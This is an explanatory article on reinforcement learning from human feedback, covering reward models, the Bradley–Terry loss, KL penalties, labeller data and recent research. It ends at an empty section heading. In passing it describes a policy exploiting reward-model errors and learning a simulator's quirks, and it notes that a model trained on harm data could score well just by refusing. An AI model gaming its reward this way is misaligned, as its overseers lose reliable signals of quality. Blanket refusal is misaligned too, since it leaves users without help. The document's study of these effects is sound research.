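# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: training language models on human preferences

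## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It works roughly as follows for a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. People read two or more responses to the same request and record which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices by scoring each response. The language model then responds to many more requests, and an algorithm adjusts it to produce higher-scoring responses.

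The method suits tasks where good work is easy to recognise but hard to define. A few lines of code can check whether a chess game ended in a win, but no formula measures whether an explanation of the tides would make sense to a child. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to such hard-to-specify problems. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI similarly explained that it used human preferences as a training signal because simple automatic metrics do not fully capture complex and subjective goals. Developers also pay people to write some example answers for the system to copy, but these are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or creativity there is seldom one correct text. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians, that people often find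 it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

### Why a pretrained model does not follow instructions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "People went to the", a model might give "Moon" a probability of 0.6 and "beach" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.3 over thousands of other tokens. To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Because each draw is random, one prompt (the text a user gives the model) can lead to many different responses. RLHF relies on this variety because it has people compare different responses to the same prompt.

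The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and at each position they compute a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text above continued with "Moon", the penalty would be −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If it continued with "beach", the penalty would be −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Developers repeatedly make small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to bring down the average penalty, which is called the pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. Grammar, factual knowledge and some ability to reason all help with prediction, so a model with a low loss has acquired a good deal of each.

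Nothing in this procedure trains a model to do what a user asks. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3, a pretrained model from 2020, the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", the completion OpenAI published began "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and continued with the same request about relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. This is a reasonable continuation, since a web page that contains one such instruction may well be a list of them. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained the behaviour this way in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern as if the prompt were text on a random web page.

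*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives further examples. When prompted in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts and no story. When asked what a variable does in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem but did not select among the outputs, and they report that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time. The pretrained model can often produce the answer a user wants, but it gives too much probability to other continuations.

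### Policy, reward and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and changes to get higher rewards. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model already has this form, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, so in RLHF the policy is the language model being trained. The model usually receives one reward for a complete response, then begins again with a new prompt.

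In a video game, the reward can be the score on the screen, but people have to judge written answers, and training needs far more rewards than they could give by hand. RLHF therefore uses a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to take a prompt and a response and return a single number. This model only approximates the judgements of the people who made the comparisons. If a policy is trained to maximize the reward model's score with no other constraint, it may produce responses that score well because of the model's errors but that nobody likes.

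Training usually restrains the policy by comparing it with a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning began. It subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. To compute it at one token position, the policy's probability for each possible token is multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the reference model's, and the results are added up.

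Suppose only two tokens could open a response about the Moon landing: "People", which leads into a simple account, and "Apollo", which leads into a technical one. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy gives "People" 0.9 and "Apollo" 0.1. The KL divergence is then

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

If the policy had stayed at 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence would be zero. At 0.99 and 0.01, it would be about 0.64. The divergence is not symmetrical, so swapping the two models in the first calculation gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. It also adds up over a response, so a divergence of 0.37 nats at each of 50 tokens would total about 18.4 nats.

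A number called the KL coefficient, written β, converts nats into points of reward, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

With β at 0.1, the shift of 18.4 nats subtracts 1.84 points from the training objective, so the shift raises the objective overall only if the reward model scores the new responses more than 1.84 points higher on average. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point but limits how far training can raise the score.

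### One prompt through the three stages

Most later work is modeled on the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The procedure has three stages, which the Moon-landing prompt can illustrate if we suppose it was one of the training prompts.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. A labeller, one of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired for the project, reads the prompt and writes a good response, in this case a few short sentences about astronauts, a rocket and a walk on the Moon. The developers then continue training GPT-3 on this and thousands of similar demonstrations, with the same next-token penalty as in pretraining. In the demonstrations, an attempt to carry out the instruction always follows it, never a list of further instructions, so the model becomes more likely to answer. This fixes much of the original problem, but the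 method is limited because it relies on imitation. As Lambert explains, it trains the model token by token towards one particular text and gives it no examples of what to avoid.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes several responses to the prompt, between four and nine in OpenAI's case. One might be simple and correct, another might include details of lunar orbit that confuse a six-year-old, and a third might contain factual errors. A labeller ranks them from best to worst, and each ranking is converted into comparisons between pairs of responses. The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with its last layer replaced so that it returns one score instead of probabilities for tokens. Training adjusts it until the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher than the other. This training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a larger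 gap in score makes the labeller more likely to choose the higher-scoring response. Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no labeller has read.

The third stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The policy begins as another copy of the fine-tuned model. It receives the Moon-landing prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty. The algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly, making the response's tokens more probable after that prompt if the result was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. The cycle repeats over tens of thousands of prompts without a labeller. Developers can also return to the second stage, collect comparisons of the improved policy's responses and train a new reward model, although Ouyang and colleagues took most of their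 comparisons from the supervised models.

InstructGPT's published response to the Moon landing prompt starts "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and adds that they sent the pictures back to Earth for everyone to see. The response has little detail, but it answers the prompt and a child could follow it. Across OpenAI's test prompts, labellers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT's responses are better in a narrow sense. Ouyang and colleagues state that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to human values at large.

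OpenAI suggested in 2022 that reinforcement learning from human feedback mainly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with clever prompts, since the training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. The LIMA paper (short for "Less Is More for Alignment") went further. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users, so a small set of examples should be enough. Lambert accepts part of this. The second version of OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, changed the later training and left most of the pretraining alone, yet its average on a set of common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48, which suggests that the first version had left a lot of ability unused. But he rejects the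 word "superficial", because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can change more than format: it can lead a pretrained model to write out long chains of reasoning and do better on a range of reasoning tests. He expects the "unlocking" view to hold only when the later training is light, which is no longer the case at the leading companies.

### The place of the method in 2026

Post-training now refers to everything developers do to turn a pretrained model into a finished product, including RLHF. Lambert divides it into three kinds of optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format and the basics of following instructions. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, works on style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. The newest kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as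 a known answer to a mathematics problem or a test that a program must pass. Developers vary the order and number of steps and often go through several rounds. In some 2026 recipes, they train a separate specialist model for each domain and then transfer what the specialists have learned into a single final model.

Reinforcement learning has meanwhile grown from a small part of the computing budget to the largest. Lambert (2026), in the December 2026 lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, presents figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining's share of the two companies' computing power fell from 67% to 7%, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

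Individual models show the same shift. The table compares Ouyang and colleagues' numbers for InstructGPT with those for three later models from Lambert's lecture. A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation done in a day at a quadrillion operations per second, and a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip.

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining |
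|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters (2022) | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 60 petaflop/s-days | about 2% |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million GPU-hours | 0.14 million GPU-hours | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million GPU-hours | about 7.1 million GPU-hours | more than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million GPU-hours (estimate) | about 0.44 million GPU-hours | about 4 times (estimate) |

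Measuring in GPU-hours somewhat overstates the change. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating responses, which leaves the chips partly idle, so Lambert cautions that its share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of GPU-hours.

More importantly, Lambert's figures cover all kinds of reinforcement learning, and much of the growth lies outside RLHF. DeepSeek R1 became known for its use of verifiable rewards, and Lambert describes current frontier practice as training agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, in around a million simulated environments. His figures do not separate out the part based on human comparisons, which could have stayed flat or even shrunk while the total rose from 5% to 55%.

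## Preparing a starting model and collecting human comparisons

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining penalty to labellers' demonstrations, but developers usually count only the tokens of the response. For a prompt x and a demonstration with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to token t after the prompt and the demonstration's earlier tokens. At every position the model continues the labeller's text and never its own, which is why the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) classes the method as off-policy learning.

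Reinforcement learning, by contrast, adjusts the probabilities of responses that the policy itself has written. If a model answers some kind of request well only once in a thousand attempts, the algorithm will seldom have a good answer to reinforce. This is the main reason imitation comes first, and *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) makes the same point about any training on a model's own output. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent needed a round of imitation before its attempts were well-formed enough to grade.

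Reinforcement learning needs a starting model that already attempts the task, but people don't have to write thousands of demonstrations to produce one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, skipped the demonstration stage when they built an assistant at Anthropic. They used context distillation, which trains a model to respond without a long introductory prompt much as it would respond with one. Their prompt contained sample conversations with a helpful assistant.

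One limit of imitation is that a model with a lower loss on held-out demonstrations does not necessarily give better responses. Ouyang and colleagues saw this when they trained InstructGPT's supervised model on demonstrations for 16 passes. Its loss on held-out demonstrations showed overfitting after the first pass, when developers would normally stop, but further passes improved both its reward-model scores and people's ratings. The researchers therefore chose their final supervised model by reward-model score. For the copy that went on to reinforcement learning, they made only two passes and mixed in 10% pretraining text.

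One cause, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), is that the loss does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. It penalizes probability placed on "1959" where the demonstration has "1969" as much as the same probability placed on a harmless synonym. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) adds that the loss pushes the model to give some probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones.

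*What Broke & Why* argues more broadly that imitation can teach anything someone can demonstrate, but not what people can only judge, and that the imitator can at best equal the demonstrator. The summarisation results fit this view, since labellers preferred summaries from models trained with feedback to the human-written ones in the dataset. The feedback-trained models also beat purely supervised ones, although differences in length explained about a third of that gap for models with 6.7 billion parameters.

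The stronger claim that imitation leads models to memorise while reinforcement learning leads them to generalise is less well supported. Chu and colleagues popularised it in 2025 with experiments on synthetic tasks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that such comparisons often relied on demonstrations of uneven quality or on small, early models, and that many tested whether a model kept its old abilities, not whether it gained new ones. The effect of imitation probably depends heavily on the demonstrations. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training*, training on a worked solution that the model would almost never produce can extend its abilities, whereas training on replies it already writes mainly changes how often it writes them.

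### Choosing prompts and labellers

OpenAI wanted to train on the instructions that customers would give, but customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so labellers wrote the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions followed by several sample queries and answers, and some were based on uses that people had described when they joined OpenAI's waiting list. OpenAI trained an early version of InstructGPT on these prompts and released it in beta in early 2021. It then collected prompts from customers who tried that model in the Playground, a web interface where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed.

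The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most about 200 prompts from each user, and filtered personal information out of the training set. They also kept each user's prompts within a single split, so no customer contributed to both training and testing. This left three training datasets:

| Dataset | What labellers added | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
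| Supervised fine-tuning | A written response | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The first row overstates the variety of the demonstrations, because OpenAI built several training examples from one instruction by swapping in different sample queries. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens for labellers' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Over 96% of the material was in English. In the reward-model dataset, 45.6% of customers' prompts were requests to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were requests for ideas.

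OpenAI recruited about 40 labellers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after screening them. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked responses, and the researchers checked how often the candidates' answers matched their own. Candidates also wrote responses to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but their final selection was subjective. This screening finds careful workers, but it also favours people who already share the researchers' judgement.

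Anthropic screened its workers less strictly. Bai and colleagues looked at the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not filter anyone for agreement.

### Writing the instructions

OpenAI's labellers had to infer what the user wanted and judge whether each response was helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims can conflict, so the instructions had to rank them. Labellers put helpfulness first when they compared responses to train the reward model, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases when they evaluated the finished model, because that was what it really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues explain that a model that puts harmlessness first must sometimes refuse requests, and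 they left the design of refusals to later work.

Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. In a separate task about harm, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* of two responses, so that the conversation would keep getting worse and expose more of the model's weaknesses. The resulting data showed what to avoid, but beyond the first turn it contained almost no examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to dissuade the user. A model could score well just by refusing. Bai and colleagues recommend asking crowdworkers to pick the best response instead.

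### Pairs, rankings and ratings

Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn, which could come from the same model or from different ones. The conversation then continued from the chosen response. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

Ranking several responses to a prompt produces more comparisons than choosing between two. A labeller who orders k responses produces k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. OpenAI's 33,207 prompts would have given between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before it discarded ties. Some of these pairs follow from others rather than from separate judgements, because a labeller who places response A above B and B above C has also placed A above C.

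Labellers can also rate each response separately instead of comparing responses. OpenAI's labellers did both. Before ranking the responses, they scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Lambert reports that developers usually train on the comparisons and keep ratings as extra information. Comparisons don't show whether a response is good by any absolute standard, and Lambert points out that the preferred response may only be the less incorrect of two bad ones.

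Some interfaces also record how strongly a person prefers one response. Anthropic's used an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison at the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally.

### Measuring agreement

OpenAI's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, who were not screened and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Labellers choosing at random between two options, with no ties, would agree half the time. Ouyang and colleagues call the labellers' agreement rates quite high for such a complex task. These rates are close to the 73% agreement among researchers in the earlier work on summaries.

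Agreement rates give a rough estimate of how noisy such data are. If every pair has a right answer and each labeller independently picks it with probability p, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 72.6% then implies a p of about 0.84, or roughly one wrong label in six. In reality, some pairs are nearly equal and some disagreements are matters of taste, so part of the apparent error is a real difference in preferences.

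Anthropic's figure of about 63% is lower but not directly comparable, because it measures how often the company's researchers agreed with crowdworkers who had not been selected for agreement. It comes from about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were unusually hard.

### Why comparisons should come from the current policy

A reward model learns from responses that labellers have seen. As reinforcement learning improves the policy, the reward model has to score responses increasingly unlike those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they blamed on a shortage of comparisons between good responses.

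They addressed this by refreshing the data roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses more alike, which leaves crowdworkers fewer differences to judge, so they offered several versions of the policy in the interface at once.

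The helpfulness data came in three batches: 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model, 52,000 of responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several (usually 16), and 22,000 of responses from the refreshed policies. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the first batch, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. Its accuracy fell as the responses improved and the differences between them became subtler.

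Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies this process produced, but those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two policies with identical settings, one using the 44,000 initial comparisons and the other using an equal number drawn evenly from the three batches. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data. This is good evidence that newer data helps, although only a third of the mixture came from the refreshed policies, so the experiment does not isolate their contribution. The crowdworkers may also have become better at the job as the project went on.

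Because comparisons need refreshing as the model changes, their collection has to be timed to fit training. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000, as six weekly deliveries. The first weeks are spent largely on calibrating the work, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. If the training pipeline is not ready, the comparisons become outdated. Demonstrations avoid this problem because they do not depend on what the current model writes. Little public evidence exists on current practice, since Lambert knows of no open model in 2026 whose developers have released all their human preference data and how they collected it.

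### Choosing what to ask

With weekly updates, response pairs are still chosen largely at random. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) updated their models after every 64 choices and selected each pair by how much the reward model would learn from a person's choice between the two responses.

The team began with Gemma, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt in a batch of 64, the current policy wrote 16 responses, and the program sent two of them for a choice. It then updated the reward model to make the 64 observed choices more probable, and straight afterwards used the updated reward model to adjust the policy. For a response Y and a rival Y′, the policy update multiplies the direction that makes Y more probable by

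p(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε,

where p is the reward model's prediction. If p is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.3 + ε for Y, and for Y′ it is −0.3 + ε. The small positive number ε, which the team calls an affirmative nudge, turned out to be important: without it, performance collapsed after some number of batches unless the team lowered the learning rate, which also cost performance. A KL penalty held the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters. The policy also learned from pairs that nobody had judged, including the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, and from a second batch of 64 prompts.

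To choose the pairs, the team attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which predicts the probability that one response will be chosen over the other. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs, and the program picks the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most. If half the networks predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the variance is 0.16, and an answer would show which half is right. If all of them predict 0.5, the variance is zero, and an answer would add little information because every network gives the two responses equal chances. For a prompt about whether a remark on water intake expressed a positive or a negative sentiment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

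With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000, a reduction of more than tenfold. Offline RLHF, which collects every comparison on the initial model's responses, then trains the reward model and then the policy, is a weak baseline. The team also tried a version that retrained both models every 400 batches (25,600 choices), and one that updated them continuously but picked pairs at random. Both did much better than offline RLHF, though not as well as the full method. A developer who already refreshes its data would therefore see a smaller reduction.

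The experiment also used simulated choices instead of human ones. They came from a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. The same simulator judged the final win rates, so a policy that had learned its quirks would have looked successful. Asghari and colleagues further project that a million choices would be as effective as a billion, but they get this by extending fitted curves well beyond their data of about 200,000 choices.

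Zhang (2026) argues in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that uncertainty estimates are unreliable when there are few comparisons, and that training may then abandon promising kinds of response too early. Zhang's method uses past comparisons to compute a bonus for responses about which little is known, and it outperformed the existing methods in Zhang's tests.

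### Feedback from ordinary conversations

Users also judge responses without being asked, by complaining, correcting mistakes or saying thank you. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such reactions from WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, without using any paid comparisons.

In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The language model gpt-oss-120b sorted the full collection into five levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to clear thanks. Peng and colleagues discarded the neutral level and kept about 186,000 responses, each with a rating instead of a comparison.

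Some complaints are also unfair, as when a user objects to a correct refusal. The researchers found and fixed only 572 such cases, but this had a large effect on the smaller of their two reward models. The fix raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on test prompts where refusal was right. On harmless prompts, it lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%, because the model wrongly scored refusals above real answers more often.

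An unknown share of the ratings may reflect a language model's judgement rather than users' opinions. When a message was ambiguous, the labelling instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to assess the response itself and mark it as good or bad.

The larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, had mixed results on standard tests. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below seven of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison. But it scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better response despite differences in length and style. The best conventional model scored 62.8%. Reward models did better when the same amount of training data came from ten times as many users.

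Peng and colleagues also used the reward model to train a version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. When the pairs came from responses the model had written before training, its average score over six benchmarks rose only from 58.1 to 58.6. When the model wrote new responses as it trained, the average reached 62.6.

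## Training and testing the reward model

### From choices to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, links labellers' choices to scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden positive strength and that a judge picks response A over response B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

If A is three times as strong as B, judges pick it three times out of four. A neural network's output can be negative, so developers treat the score r as the natural logarithm of the strength, which makes the strength e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength then gives

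P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Training looks for the parameters that make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. As Lambert derives it, this means averaging the logarithm of each choice's probability over the dataset and reversing the sign. For one comparison in which the labeller preferred A, the loss is

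L = −ln σ(r(A) − r(B)).

This is the same penalty as in pretraining, with the labeller's choice in place of the next token. Suppose a labeller preferred a simple account of the Moon landing to one full of orbital mechanics. If the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The table gives the probability and loss for other gaps, along with the slope, which is how fast the loss falls as the gap widens.

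| Score gap, preferred minus rejected | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Comparisons that the reward model gets wrong change it much more during training than those it already predicts well, which hardly change it. Mislabelled comparisons are often among those it gets wrong, so a few careless labels can affect the model more than their number suggests.

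The basic loss ignores how strongly the labeller preferred A. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap before applying σ. If a labeller rated two responses 5 and 2, the margin could be 3. A score gap of 3 would then give a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.05, so training would keep pushing the scores apart. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale.

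### Why only differences between scores count

If the reward model added 10 to the score of every response to the Moon-landing prompt, the gap between any two scores would stay the same, so every probability and loss would too. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores. That level can also differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers compare only responses to the same prompt.

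A response that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than a response that scores 1 on another. Liu, Shi and Sun advise either fixing the level by convention or using the scores only to rank responses. The gap between two scores on the same prompt is still meaningful, because a gap of 1 always means predicted odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring response. Doubling every score would change both the predicted probabilities and the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty.

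### The network and how developers feed it

A reward model's last layer computes a single weighted sum of a long list of numbers, which the rest of the network produces at each token position. The list has 4,096 numbers in the smallest of Meta's first Llama models and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. Each position in such a network has access only to the text up to that point, so developers normally use the list from the response's final token, which covers the whole response.

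If developers trained only the weights in that sum, the procedure would be logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the difference between the two responses' lists. They usually train the whole network instead, so it can learn features that matter for quality but not for predicting text.

In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. If developers shuffle the pairs into the dataset separately, the model trains on the same text eight times in a single pass and overfits. OpenAI instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. Each prompt then produces one update, and a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than a prompt with 6. This also reduces computation, because the network scores each of the nine responses once instead of scoring two responses for each of 36 pairs.

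Another option is to model the whole ranking at once, as the developers of the early open model Starling did. The probability of a ranking is the probability of picking the top response from all of them, times the probability of picking the second from those left, and so on. For three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the correct order has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. For two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

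The usual sign of overfitting is that the loss keeps falling on the training comparisons but rises on held-out ones. The loss never reaches zero, so training can still lower it by widening the gaps between scores, even after the model ranks every training pair correctly. Wider gaps increase the loss on new pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. A gap of 5 in the wrong direction gives a loss of about 5.0. Held-out accuracy may barely change, because it depends only on the direction of each gap.

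Most developers avoid the problem by training for only one pass over the data. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, question this practice. They trained reward models from many combinations of starting model and data, and two passes produced the best result in 8 of the 18 combinations they list. Reward models trained for several passes did not necessarily produce worse policies either.

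### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

The formula assumes that all labellers share one scale of quality. Liu, Shi and Sun note that labellers differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring this can bias the scores. Differences in care are easier to model. Each labeller can be given a reliability k, which makes the probability of picking the better response σ(k × gap). With a gap of 1, a labeller with k = 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with k = 0.5 only 62%. A single k per labeller is crude, since someone may judge recipes well and computer code badly, so some newer methods let k vary with the type of prompt.

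Differences in values cause a deeper problem. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers find A slightly better than B, 40 find it much worse, and everyone picks their favourite. The reward model learns a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.4, in A's favour, even if the 40 lose far more from A than the 60 gain. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof of the general result that, when labellers differ in ways the data do not record, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by a Borda count, roughly how often each would beat the alternatives, rather than by average benefit. The paper's own model predicts a distribution of scores for each response, and these distributions had more peaks where repeated human ratings disagreed more. Better statistics cannot settle the separate question of whose preferences the final score should represent.

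The model also assumes that the noise in each comparison is independent. Random errors cancel out as the data grow, but if most labellers share a habit, such as favouring longer responses when they are tired, more comparisons from the same people will only reinforce that bias in the reward model. Pairs from one ranking are not independent either, so counting 36 pairs as 36 separate observations overstates how precisely the data determine the scores. Liu, Shi and Sun add that developers often choose later comparisons based on earlier ones, which makes valid margins of error harder to compute.

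Finally, giving each response a single score forces the model's predicted preferences to be transitive. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, and the first two gaps add up to the third. For example, if labellers choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the model has to predict that labellers will choose A over C 88% of the time.

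A group's majority preferences can break this rule even when each member is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The scores that best fit these choices are all equal, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair, although the labellers split two to one on each. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that avoid this problem by not using scores. These methods model the probability of each preference directly and train a policy to win as often as possible against another policy's responses.

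### Scoring steps

A single score for a long solution doesn't show where it went wrong, so process reward models score each step of the reasoning. Labellers typically mark every step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the mark at the end of each step. Outcome reward models need less labelling because they learn from whether the final answer was right. They estimate at every token how likely the response is to end correctly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that an outcome model cannot distinguish a sound solution from one that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning.

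Step labels are expensive, so Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tried to get intermediate scores from ordinary comparisons. An ordinary reward model produces a score at every token, but training uses only the last one, and the others are close to noise. Nikulkov added two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss, one on the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and one on the squared difference between neighbouring scores. Together they push each intermediate score towards the average final score of responses that begin the same way.

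To test the result, Nikulkov gave the models only the first half of each response and checked how often they picked the preferred one. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on full responses stayed at about 93.5%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters improved much less, from 52.3% to 57.6%. In one example, a response listed the Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The score fell sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

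Predicting how a response will end differs somewhat from finding its errors. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in mathematical solutions, an 8-billion-parameter version of Nikulkov's model scored 44.9, slightly above the best earlier method that used no step labels (43.2). A 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 78.3. Part of its lead may come from its size, but the gap is large enough to suggest that step labels are still worth collecting where errors must be found precisely.

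### Writing a critique before judging

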